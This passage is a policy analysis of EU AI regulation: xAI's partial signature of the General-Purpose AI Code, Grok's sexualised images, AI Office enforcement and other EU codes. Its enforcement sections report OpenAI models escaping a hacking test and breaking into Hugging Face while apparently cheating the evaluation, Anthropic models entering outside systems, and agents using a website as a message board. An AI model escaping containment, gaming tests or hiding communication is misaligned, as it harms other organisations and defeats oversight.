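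xAI's spending on safety fits this reading badly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She sets this against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. Under the chapter's Commitment 8, a signatory must give the people who manage systemic risk adequate staff, money, information and computing power, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out. It is hard to see how two or three people could be adequate.

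The less flattering possibility is that xAI gave up little by signing. It had already published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and could expect to reuse it. CSET judged that the chapter goes far beyond industry practice, but that counts against this explanation only if xAI meant to carry out the chapter in full. A company that planned to do the minimum risked little by signing, because nobody could fine it for a year and it could withdraw at any time.

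### xAI's safety framework, from 2025 to 2026

xAI published a finished framework on 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement. In this *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The Code's chapter requires signatories to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first two fit under malicious use, but manipulation was missing as a category.

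xAI's framework set two numerical thresholds. The company would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test. The second threshold used MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model passed if it was dishonest less than half the time, a very lenient standard but one that outsiders could see.

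At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) released the next version under a new name, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, and wrote in its opening that it complied with California's new frontier AI law, which took effect two days later. The document still discussed two major categories of risk.

The EU chapter's influence is obvious only in the version of 30 June 2026, in which xAI (2026) adopted all four risks and credited the chapter for them in footnotes. xAI also followed the chapter's process for identifying risks. *Indicator Risk Identification* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which compares several companies' frameworks with the Code, describes a structured process in which signatories list possible risks and analyse their nature and sources. The June framework also aims for stronger security. In it, xAI names insiders and state-sponsored attackers among the threats,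 whereas in the August 2025 version it claimed only to stop a motivated non-state thief.

In other ways the new framework is weaker. It omits both numerical thresholds and the names of the tests. xAI now writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before release, but doesn't state what the tiers are. The framework has separate passages on weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, but none on harmful manipulation. The AI Office may have received a fuller version, since the Code lets companies keep sensitive details out of what they publish. Still, an outsider could check less in June 2026 than in August 2025. One possible reason is that publishing a number becomes riskier for a company once a regulator can impose fines.

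The dates suggest that xAI was responding more to enforcement than to its signature. It adapted the framework to California's law two days before that law took effect. It adapted the framework to the EU's chapter eleven months after agreeing to sign it, but only about a month before the Commission could impose fines. xAI has also changed its products for the Act without any voluntary commitment. According to *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company, by then called SpaceXAI, was to put invisible watermarks in Grok's text in all regions from 7 November 2026, citing the Act. Customers can turn the watermark off for individual models.

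### The Grok images

The first serious test of the signed chapter came within months. In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, and by December users of X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, describes a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made on X between 25 December and 1 January. In 53% of them people wore minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18, though not all of these wore minimal clothing. Simple requests were enough to get such images, so users didn't have to trick the model.

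AI Forensics asked the AI Office to investigate whether xAI had kept its commitments under the Code. The safety chapter mentions risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and AI Forensics argued that xAI had therefore committed to identifying those risks. This slightly overstates the commitment. Signatories must always treat the four main risks as systemic, but they use a structured process to decide whether other risks, including those from these images, are systemic too. A company could conclude that the images were harmful but not a systemic risk as the Act defines it. That conclusion would be awkward to defend after Grok had produced so many of them, but the June 2026 framework still has no risk category for them.

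The Commission turned to the Digital Services Act instead. According to Euronews, it ordered X to preserve documents and requested information, and a spokesperson threatened to use the law's "full enforcement toolbox" if X's new restrictions on Grok did not work. The Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026 (Werner, *EU Opens New Investigation into X Over Grok Deepfake Scandal*, 2026). The outcome was still undecided in early December 2026, according to Vergnolle.

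The Commission's choice to use the Digital Services Act was understandable, because it could already impose fines under that law, while its powers over model providers did not begin until August 2026. The images were also spreading on a platform that the law clearly covers. But AI Forensics pointed out that the law did not cover Grok's own website and app, where users could make even more explicit material. An investigation of the model could have covered the platform, the website and the app.

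The Transparency chapter might also have helped here. On its documentation form, companies describe how they screen training data for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Vergnolle mentions accusations that xAI trained Grok on abuse material. The AI Office can now demand this information from xAI under the Act, but xAI never promised to keep it on file in the Code's format.

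The signed chapter seems to have played no visible part in the EU's response. Lawmakers wrote a new rule instead. European Newsroom reported early in 2026 that the EU was considering a ban on sexual deepfakes under the AI Act, and a ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are better than vigorously enforcing the old ones.

Signing did not keep xAI out of other trouble under the Act either. *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in October 2025 a Dutch privacy regulator's findings about chatbots' election advice appeared to expose early violations of the rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI and Mistral had signed the whole Code.

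### Should companies be able to choose chapters?

Letting companies choose has an obvious advantage, since it brings in those that would refuse the whole. It also has a cost, because a company that would have accepted the whole can now drop the part it likes least. Suppose that signing the safety chapter is worth $10 million to each of two companies. The copyright chapter would cost one of them a net $4 million and the other a net $30 million. (The figures are invented, and the example leaves out the Transparency chapter.)

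| Net cost of the copyright chapter | If companies must sign both or neither | If companies can choose |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | Signs both and gains $6 million | Signs safety only and gains $10 million |
| $30 million | Signs neither, because both would lose it $20 million | Signs safety only and gains $10 million |

If companies can choose which chapters to sign, the second company makes safety commitments it otherwise wouldn't, but the first no longer makes copyright commitments. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many companies of each kind there are and how much one values safety commitments over copyright ones.

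In practice the Commission seems to have lost very little, since no other company on its list signed only part of the Code. Even Google, which resembles the first company in the table, signed all of it. The most likely reason is reputation. The Commission lists xAI separately, below the full signatories, with a sentence about what xAI still has to prove, and a company selling to European governments would not want to be listed that way.

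The table leaves out a fairness objection. When a company drops the Copyright chapter, authors, publishers and other rights holders lose out, and they have no say in the decision. The Act requires the company to respect their opt-outs, but only the chapter gives them a complaints procedure and notice of changes to the company's crawlers. The companies most likely to drop the chapter are also the ones whose data practices would give rights holders the most to complain about.

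A company that signs one chapter and refuses two does, however, show the AI Office where its practices are likely to differ most from the Code. This helps the office, which has limited staff, decide what to ask about first. An outright refusal like Meta's is less helpful for this.

The Commission could have discouraged partial signatures by reserving some of the benefits of signing, such as its promise of close cooperation, for companies that signed all three chapters. This would have made no difference to Google and might have driven xAI away. The Commission stood to lose only xAI's safety commitments, and their value depends on whether the AI Office holds xAI to them.

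## Conduct and enforcement since August 2025

For the year after companies signed the Code, the AI Office could ask them questions but couldn't make them answer. It relied on talks, and signatories had a forum for talks that other companies lacked. On 2 August 2026 the Office gained the power to demand answers. The Commission has since named two companies that received such demands, OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed the whole Code.

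### A year of talks

In the first year, the AI Office did most of its supervision through what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. It discussed with each company how the company assessed and reduced systemic risks, and pressed for improvements. On its help site for the Act, the Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". It planned to intensify them after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where talks were not enough. Mätzler, whose firm saw this supervision first-hand as a representative of providers, describes it as "very cooperative".

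The Commission didn't reserve these talks for signatories. It describes them as dialogues with providers of the most advanced models, and Meta, which did not sign the Code, was in touch with it before launching an agent in the EU. A non-signatory could probably get much the same informal guidance about its own models.

The Signatory Taskforce is more exclusive. In it, signatories work with the AI Office on applying the Code consistently. The European Commission publishes the taskforce's rules and list of members. Werner (2026) reported in February, in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, that the taskforce was meant to help companies prepare for enforcement.

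Members of the Taskforce can find out how the AI Office interprets a vague commitment before the Office questions them about it, and they can argue for an interpretation that suits them. This could be a large advantage, because signatories have agreed to interpret their commitments in line with the Office's guidance. Companies that have not signed the Code have to work from published documents. But the Taskforce's discussions are not public, so it is hard to tell how much members have gained.

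OpenAI and Anthropic made identical commitments by signing the Code, but they did not cooperate equally. Before enforcement began, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its newest model and Anthropic did not, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. A Commission spokesman called the exchanges with Anthropic constructive but said they had not reached the stage of offering access.

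### New powers and a small staff

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the Office's new powers as steps of increasing severity. The mildest is a demand for information. The Office can evaluate the model itself, possibly with access to its source code, if the answers are not enough or if the Office's scientific panel raises an alert. The most severe step is an order to change or withdraw a model. Before an evaluation or an order, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company.

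A fine would take time because the Commission must first open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings, and let it inspect the file and reply in writing. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out this procedure. The extra time given to older models also limits what the Office can do for now. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, advised companies to work out which of their models the Office can already act on and to record their reasoning.

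The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, similarly put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. If about a dozen developers are above the systemic-risk threshold, the safety team has roughly three people per developer.

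The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Office also gets help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who serve two-year terms, according to the European Commission. They include Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code. An Oxford professor advises the Office on testing models. The Commission has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on a model and suspect its provider of breaking the Act.

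These numbers matter because the promise of lighter treatment encourages companies to sign only if the normal treatment is burdensome. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its few enforcement staff on the small number of companies with the most capable models. Most of those companies have signed, so if the Office followed her advice, signatories would get more attention than a small developer that had ignored the Code.

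Politics may weaken enforcement too. In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, and President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, feared a similar American reaction to enforcement of the AI Act, according to Bertuzzi, in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

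### The first requests for information

The Office first used its powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent providers a document titled "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Two days later Virkkunen confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said some developers of the most advanced models had received them, but she did not name any. At least one more set of questions followed in the autumn.

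| | Safety requests, August | Copyright requests, August | Requests about escaped models, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received them | Some providers of the most advanced models, not named | More than 30 companies, not named | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Why these companies | The Office already had close dialogue with some of the others | They had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions | Their models had broken into outside organisations |
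| What the Office asked | How they stop people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use | How they comply with EU copyright rules | Every case of a model breaching containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they have changed since |

The names in the last column come from the most reliable source, the European Commission's notice *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. According to the notice, the panel had contributed questions to the requests since a special meeting on 9 October.

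Press reports from October are less clear about which requests they describe. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. That day Virkkunen gave a speech in Dublin about requests on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the subjects of the August requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, presents the speech as revealing requests sent to the two companies. But Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) points out that Virkkunen did not name any company in Dublin. OpenAI and Anthropic are obvious candidates and may well have received the August requests too, but the Commission has not confirmed this.

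The evidence that Google received a request is weaker still. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) lists Google among the companies preparing for enforcement. Euractiv asked Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Anthropic whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Neither article reports that the Commission had sent Google anything.

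By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings or fines against model providers under the AI Act. When journalists write that it is "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, they mean that it is asking the companies questions. The Commission has not been especially slow. Under the Digital Services Act, it opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, but Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

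### Did signatories get lighter treatment?

The Commission promised to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, not to leave them alone, so it did not break its promise by naming two companies that are both signatories. The August questions were about security, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. The Safety and Security chapter covers all three, so a signatory should have had its answers ready.

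The names are also weak evidence because most of the leading developers have signed. Of the nine Western companies that had probably crossed the systemic-risk threshold by mid-2025, seven signed the safety chapter. If the Office had picked two of the nine at random, there would have been a 58% chance that both had signed it. The choice was not random, since both companies' models had just broken into other organisations' systems. A fair test would compare them with a company that had a similar incident but had not signed the Code, and the Commission has not disclosed how it treats such companies.

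The Office was fairly patient with both companies. According to Bot Mutiny, they briefed the Commission in July and voluntarily handed over documents, and it sent formal requests only after finding these insufficient. This may be what "increased trust" means in practice, but the Office may equally treat any cooperative company this way, given its stated preference for dialogue.

Virkkunen's explanation of the August requests points to the second reading. She told Euractiv that the Office had not questioned every provider because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them. On her account, a company could avoid a formal request by talking to the Office, which it can do without signing. Signing probably helps indirectly, because it gives a company more chances to talk to the Office, in the Taskforce and elsewhere.

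The Office chose companies for the copyright requests based on what they had failed to do, such as provide a summary of their training content. The Code does not cover that summary, so signing did not protect a company from being chosen for that reason. The Commission listed 22 signatories at the time, including xAI. Even if all of them had received a copyright request, at least nine of the more than 30 recipients had not signed, unless some had signed privately. So the Office questions companies that haven't signed, though we can't tell whether it questions them more often or in more detail, as the guidelines warned it might.

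No difference has come to light in how the Office has handled Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October that the first requests had gone to providers "around the world". That could include a Chinese company or mean only America and Europe. Meta had published a training summary for Muse Spark, so the Office had no reason to contact it about a missing summary, although it might have had other reasons to ask about copyright.

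This secrecy weakens the inducement. Before enforcement began, Christoph argued that visibly stricter treatment of non-signatories would give other companies a tangible reason to sign and present Meta with a clear choice. He also suggested asking all signatories to show how they were keeping their commitments. The Office instead questioned a selection of companies without naming them. It may be pressing Meta hard in private, but another company thinking of not signing can see only that two signatories are under scrutiny and nobody has been fined.

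### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the AI Act does not apply to these incidents. Both incidents happened while the companies were testing models, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service.

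The Commission takes a middle position. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Office won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that it can act if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face, which has EU customers, as an example. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison makes sense as policy, since an escaped model can do the same harm whether or not it was on sale, but it is harder to reconcile with a law whose duties mostly begin when a company places a model on the market.

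Signing could work against a company in this dispute. The Office can ask signatories whether they kept their promises about testing and reporting before release, even where it is unclear whether the Act applies. A non-signatory could reply that the Act does not cover its laboratory. The disadvantage is limited, because the Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the Code.

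### Are signatories more transparent?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of how signatories and other companies behave. The annual index scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves, and how people use them. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Of those, seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six, partly with AI agents. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

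Signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average than the other companies. This figure counts xAI as a signatory, although it did not sign the chapter on transparency. Moving xAI to the other group widens the gap to about 19 points, while keeping it among the signatories but leaving out IBM shrinks the gap to about 4. With only 13 companies, a single unusual one can change the result substantially.

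Even a reliable gap would not show that signing made companies more open. The researchers finished scoring before October 2025, at most two months after most signatories had joined, which left very little time for companies to change what they publish. Companies that were already open had less to lose by signing, as the joining condition predicts. The type of customer could also explain both signing and openness. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were much more transparent than the rest, and three of the four in this group (IBM, Writer and Amazon) had signed. The fourth, AI21 Labs, had not signed but scored 66, far above most signatories.

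The researchers call the signatories' scores only "slightly higher" and attribute most of the difference to disclosures about how models are used, such as usage policies. They also warn that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts into the index. Companies that prepared their own reports scored much higher, and five of the seven full signatories did so, compared with two of the other six companies.

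The index also measures public disclosure, which the Code hardly requires. Most of the Transparency chapter concerns documents that companies show to officials in confidence. Mistral AI signed every chapter, and its score still fell by 37 points in a year, more than Meta's fall of 29. Some of that may be due to changes in the scoring criteria, but a company can become much less open with the public without breaking the Code.

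### Safety frameworks and incident reports

The largest signatories have published the safety frameworks that the Code requires. This is weak evidence that the Code changed anything, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had theirs, and Meta has one without having signed. The Code's influence shows more in how companies present their work. As enforcement approached and xAI revised its framework, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency practices line up with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The European Commission states that most of the relevant providers are implementing the Code, but it has not published the evidence.

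Incident reports are a better test, because a company has to volunteer bad news about itself. The biggest test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills. Two of the models escaped from the test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Stan, they were trying to cheat on the evaluation. Euronews' *'Unprecedented': OpenAI model autonomously hacked another AI company* (2026) reported the break-in on 22 July. A week later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests.

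The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe had met the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". According to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. The official gave no dates, so outsiders can't check whether the reports met the Code's deadlines. But by the Commission's account, both signatories reported their incidents, which is the most important thing the Code requires after one.

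OpenAI's record on other incidents is worse. In September independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had not filed an incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The company also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board.

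The evidence does not establish that the RubyGems silence breached EU rules, although Euractiv's headline treats it as a breach. Companies must report "serious incidents", but the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be, as the article acknowledges. OpenAI seems to read the term narrowly. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, who sits on the Commission's scientific panel, argue that the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported but that future incidents may not have to be (Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

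The Code's strict deadlines do little about this problem, because they matter only once a company accepts that an incident is serious. In early September the Commission urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. Later that month, after weeks of press coverage and pressure from the Commission, OpenAI disclosed further cases of models acting unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. It had signed the Code more than a year earlier.

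## How the same companies answered other EU codes and pledges

The Commission has offered AI companies other voluntary schemes with different rewards from those of the General-Purpose AI Code. The AI Pact of 2024 offered no legal relief. The Code of Practice on Disinformation, which is mainly for online platforms, had no legal weight at first and gained some in 2025. A 2026 code on AI-generated content offers much the same relief as the General-Purpose AI Code. If legal relief is what persuades companies to sign, each company should be more willing to join the schemes that offer it.

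### The AI Pact

The Commission announced the Pact's first signatories on 25 September 2024, eight weeks after the AI Act entered into force and well before most of its duties applied. Each company pledged to adopt a strategy for governing its use of AI, identify which of its AI systems the Act would probably class as high-risk, and teach its staff about AI. More than half made further pledges, such as on human oversight or labelling deepfakes.

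The European Commission describes the pledges as "not legally binding" on its page about the Pact. The benefits it lists are help with understanding and preparing for the Act, more visibility for a company's safeguards, and trust. It promises nothing about fines or enforcement. Even the help was not exclusive, because the AI Office's webinars were open to organisations that had pledged nothing. In the joining condition, *F* was therefore zero and *A* was close to zero, so a company would sign only if the gain in reputation outweighed the burden of keeping the pledges. That burden was small, since a large company preparing for the Act would do most of what it pledged anyway.

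At the launch, 115 companies signed on these terms, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*. The total was about 200 by April 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI-pakten*, and more than 230 by December 2025, according to its *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025).

Some well-known companies did not sign the AI Pact. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission’s AI Pact* names three of them, and The Independent's *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* adds Anthropic and TikTok. Mistral AI was also missing from the list of signatories. Meta told Euractiv that it hadn't ruled out joining later, according to Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact*, but it was still not on the list in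 July 2026.

Nine of the 21 companies on the Commission's latest list of full signatories to the 2025 Code had joined the Pact by April 2025, before the Code existed. The nine include Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Because these companies had already joined the Pact, which offered no legal reward, their signatures on the Code are weaker evidence than they seem that relief persuades companies to sign.

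The other twelve never appeared on the Pact's list. For most of them this means little, since a small company may not have noticed the Pact. Anthropic and Mistral AI, however, did not join an undemanding scheme that offered no relief, then signed a much more demanding one that did, as we would expect if relief mattered to them. But they may also have signed the Code because it concerned the models that were their main business, while the Pact mostly concerned finished AI systems, or because by July 2025 their legal duties were only weeks away.

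### The Disinformation Code and Twitter's exit

The Code of Practice on Disinformation dates from 2018. Its signatories strengthened it in 2022, and it now contains 128 measures, such as labelling political advertising, working with fact-checkers and giving researchers access to data. Companies choose measures one by one, and must explain why if they leave any out as irrelevant to a service.

Elon Musk withdrew Twitter, now X, from the EU's disinformation code in May 2023, according to AFP's *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation* (2025). Twitter lost no legal benefit by leaving, because the code did not yet carry any. The company still had to obey the Digital Services Act, and seven months later the Commission opened an investigation of X under that law, partly about its efforts against disinformation.

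In October 2024 the signatories asked for their code to become a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (Hermanns 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). The Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the change in February 2025, and it took effect on 1 July.

Since the change, full adherence can count as an appropriate way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks that the law requires them to address, according to the European Commission. Independent auditors also check each year whether the platforms keep their commitments. After a negative finding, a platform has a month to act on the auditor's recommendations. Refusing to take part without a valid explanation can also count against a platform, which is a stronger threat than any that companies face from the Commission for not signing the 2025 Code.

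AFP reported that the platforms had pledged to "ramp up" their efforts. In fact they had promised less. The code's text was almost unchanged, but the platforms had cut the number of measures they accepted by 31%, as Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* found by comparing their 2022 and 2025 sign-up documents. (The organisation is itself a signatory and wants the code to be strong, but anyone can check its count.) Adding up its figures for each company's services gives these totals:

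| Company | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (LinkedIn, Bing, advertising) | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google (Search, YouTube, advertising) | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger) | 292 | 253 | −13% |

Microsoft cut the most, though it signed the whole 2025 Code on AI models a few months later, and Meta, which refused that Code, cut the least. So a company's general attitude to EU codes is a poor guide to what it will accept in a particular one. Meta's record is a little less impressive than the total suggests, because after announcing the end of its American fact-checking programme, it warned that it might reconsider its fact-checking commitments in Europe.

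The audits probably explain some of the cuts. LinkedIn gave "auditing challenges" as a reason for dropping several commitments and complained that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. Democracy Reporting International replies that the code's measures come with indicators that make them easier to audit than the law's general duties. That may be true, but easier audits also make it easier to catch a company breaking its commitments.

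The rules on relief may also have encouraged signatories to cut their commitments. According to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *The Code*, a signatory should accept every measure "relevant and pertinent" to its services, and it makes the first judgment of which ones qualify. A platform could therefore drop a burdensome measure as irrelevant and still claim full adherence. Google withdrew YouTube and Search from every fact-checking measure on roughly these grounds.

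About a fifth of the overall fall came from measures on political advertising, which Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped because they didn't allow political ads. American companies also had political reasons to do less about disinformation when the revised commitments came out on 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump took office.

X did not rejoin the disinformation code. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* calls it the notable exception among the major platforms. The Commission was already investigating X's handling of disinformation, so X should have had more use than most for a recognised way to show it was reducing the risk. But it may have thought that audited promises would only give investigators more evidence.

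### The 2026 code on AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies whose AI systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. It also requires deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, to disclose deepfakes and some published text. The Commission published a voluntary code on these duties in June 2026, with one section for providers of AI systems and another for deployers.

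| | 2025 Code on AI models | 2026 code on AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sign | Current and future providers of general-purpose models | Providers and deployers of generative AI, model developers, and firms that sell marking tools |
| Among the hardest commitments | Outside evaluation, reports before release, respect for copyright opt-outs | Invisible watermarks, a free detection tool, and detection that works across companies by February 2027 |
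| What a company can leave out | Any chapter | A section, but no commitment within it |
| Who enforces the duties | The AI Office | The AI Office or national authorities, depending on the system |
| Time from publication to possible fines | Almost 13 months | Less than 8 weeks for new systems |

The code on transparency of AI-generated content offers signatories nearly the same benefits as the General-Purpose AI Code. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) gives signatories the same right to rely on the code and gives other companies the same warnings about gap analyses and extra requests. The Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026) repeats the promise to focus enforcement on adherence to the code.

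WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) tells clients that following the transparency code creates a "presumption of compliance". The Commission does not promise this on its signing page, and the 2025 Code does not carry that presumption either.

The new code has an extra attraction in that a signatory can point to the same document in every country, while a company outside it may have to defend its methods to authorities in several. This matters less to the largest developers than to smaller firms, because the AI Office itself supervises a system when the same company provides both it and the underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

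The commitments are technical and fairly narrow. For images, audio and video, providers add signed metadata (information stored in the file) and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and passages under 200 tokens are exempt. Anyone should be able to check for free whether a provider's system made a piece of content. The commitments don't require a developer to let outsiders test its models or to tell the AI Office about unreleased ones.

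### Who signed it

The Commission's first list had more than 180 organisations. By 18 November 2026 there were 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers (European Commission, 2026).

Meta has signed only the providers' section of the new code. This does not suggest reluctance, because Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also signed only that section. Neither xAI nor X has signed. Nor have Amazon and IBM, although both signed the whole 2025 Code. Of the 21 companies that signed the 2025 Code in full, 11 have signed the new one.

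On 28 July, five days before the duties began, Meta announced that it was signing the transparency code. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, wrote that the code fitted the company's work on labelling since February 2024, and that Meta had confirmed its decision "earlier this week". As 28 July was a Tuesday, Meta probably confirmed it on the Monday, the last day to get onto the Commission's first list. Reinisch also warned that too many labels could end up "overwhelming people".

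Google had announced its signature four days earlier and likewise stressed what it was already doing. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) pointed to SynthID, the company's existing watermarking technology.

Meta had another reason to sign, which Reinisch did not mention. By early 2026, more than 8 million advertisers were using its AI tools to make advertisements, according to PPC Land (2026). Some of them have to label what they produce, and reliable marks from Meta make that easier. When Meta turned down the 2025 Code, few of its customers would have cared about its signature, but this time signing could matter to advertisers, the customers it depends on most.

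xAI is doing some of what the 2026 code asks without signing it. The watermark it added to Grok's text in response to the AI Act is not a hidden character but a pattern in the model's choice of words, as IT之家 explains. The opt-out for customers, which SpaceXSI's *Output Watermarking* describes, might be one reason xAI has not signed, because a signatory has to accept the whole providers' section, including watermarks on longer text. Either way, the law seems to have been enough to make xAI start watermarking, and relief was not enough to make it sign.

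Signatories have been slow to deliver the detection tools. In October OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* described a phased approach that would give researchers access to text detection first, although the code calls for a tool that ordinary users can use too. On 2 December, the day the extra time for older systems ran out, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reported that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check whether the companies' tools had written a text. The technology is immature, so the delay may be due to difficulty rather than reluctance. But companies may sign more readily if they expect the Commission to be patient.

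### What changes when the offer changes

The table shows how the leading companies responded to all four schemes. A dash means the company was not an obvious candidate for the Disinformation Code because it did not run a large online platform.

| Company | AI Pact (no relief) | Disinformation Code, 2025 | Code on AI models, 2025 | Code on AI-generated content, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes, with cuts | Yes | Yes |
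| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, with deep cuts | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Only Twitch, which it owns | Yes | No |
| IBM | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes, with small cuts | No | Yes |
| xAI and X | No | No, Twitter left in 2023 | Safety chapter only | No |
| TikTok and its owner ByteDance | No | Yes, with cuts | No | No |
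| Apple | No | No | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | – | No | No |

Google and Microsoft joined every scheme and Apple joined none, so their choices are weak evidence of whether relief persuades companies to sign. Anthropic and Mistral AI fit the case for relief best, since they stayed out of the Pact, the only scheme without relief, and joined both AI codes that offered it. Amazon and IBM did nearly the reverse. They joined the Pact and signed the first AI code in 2025, but by November 2026 they had not signed the second, which offered very similar relief.

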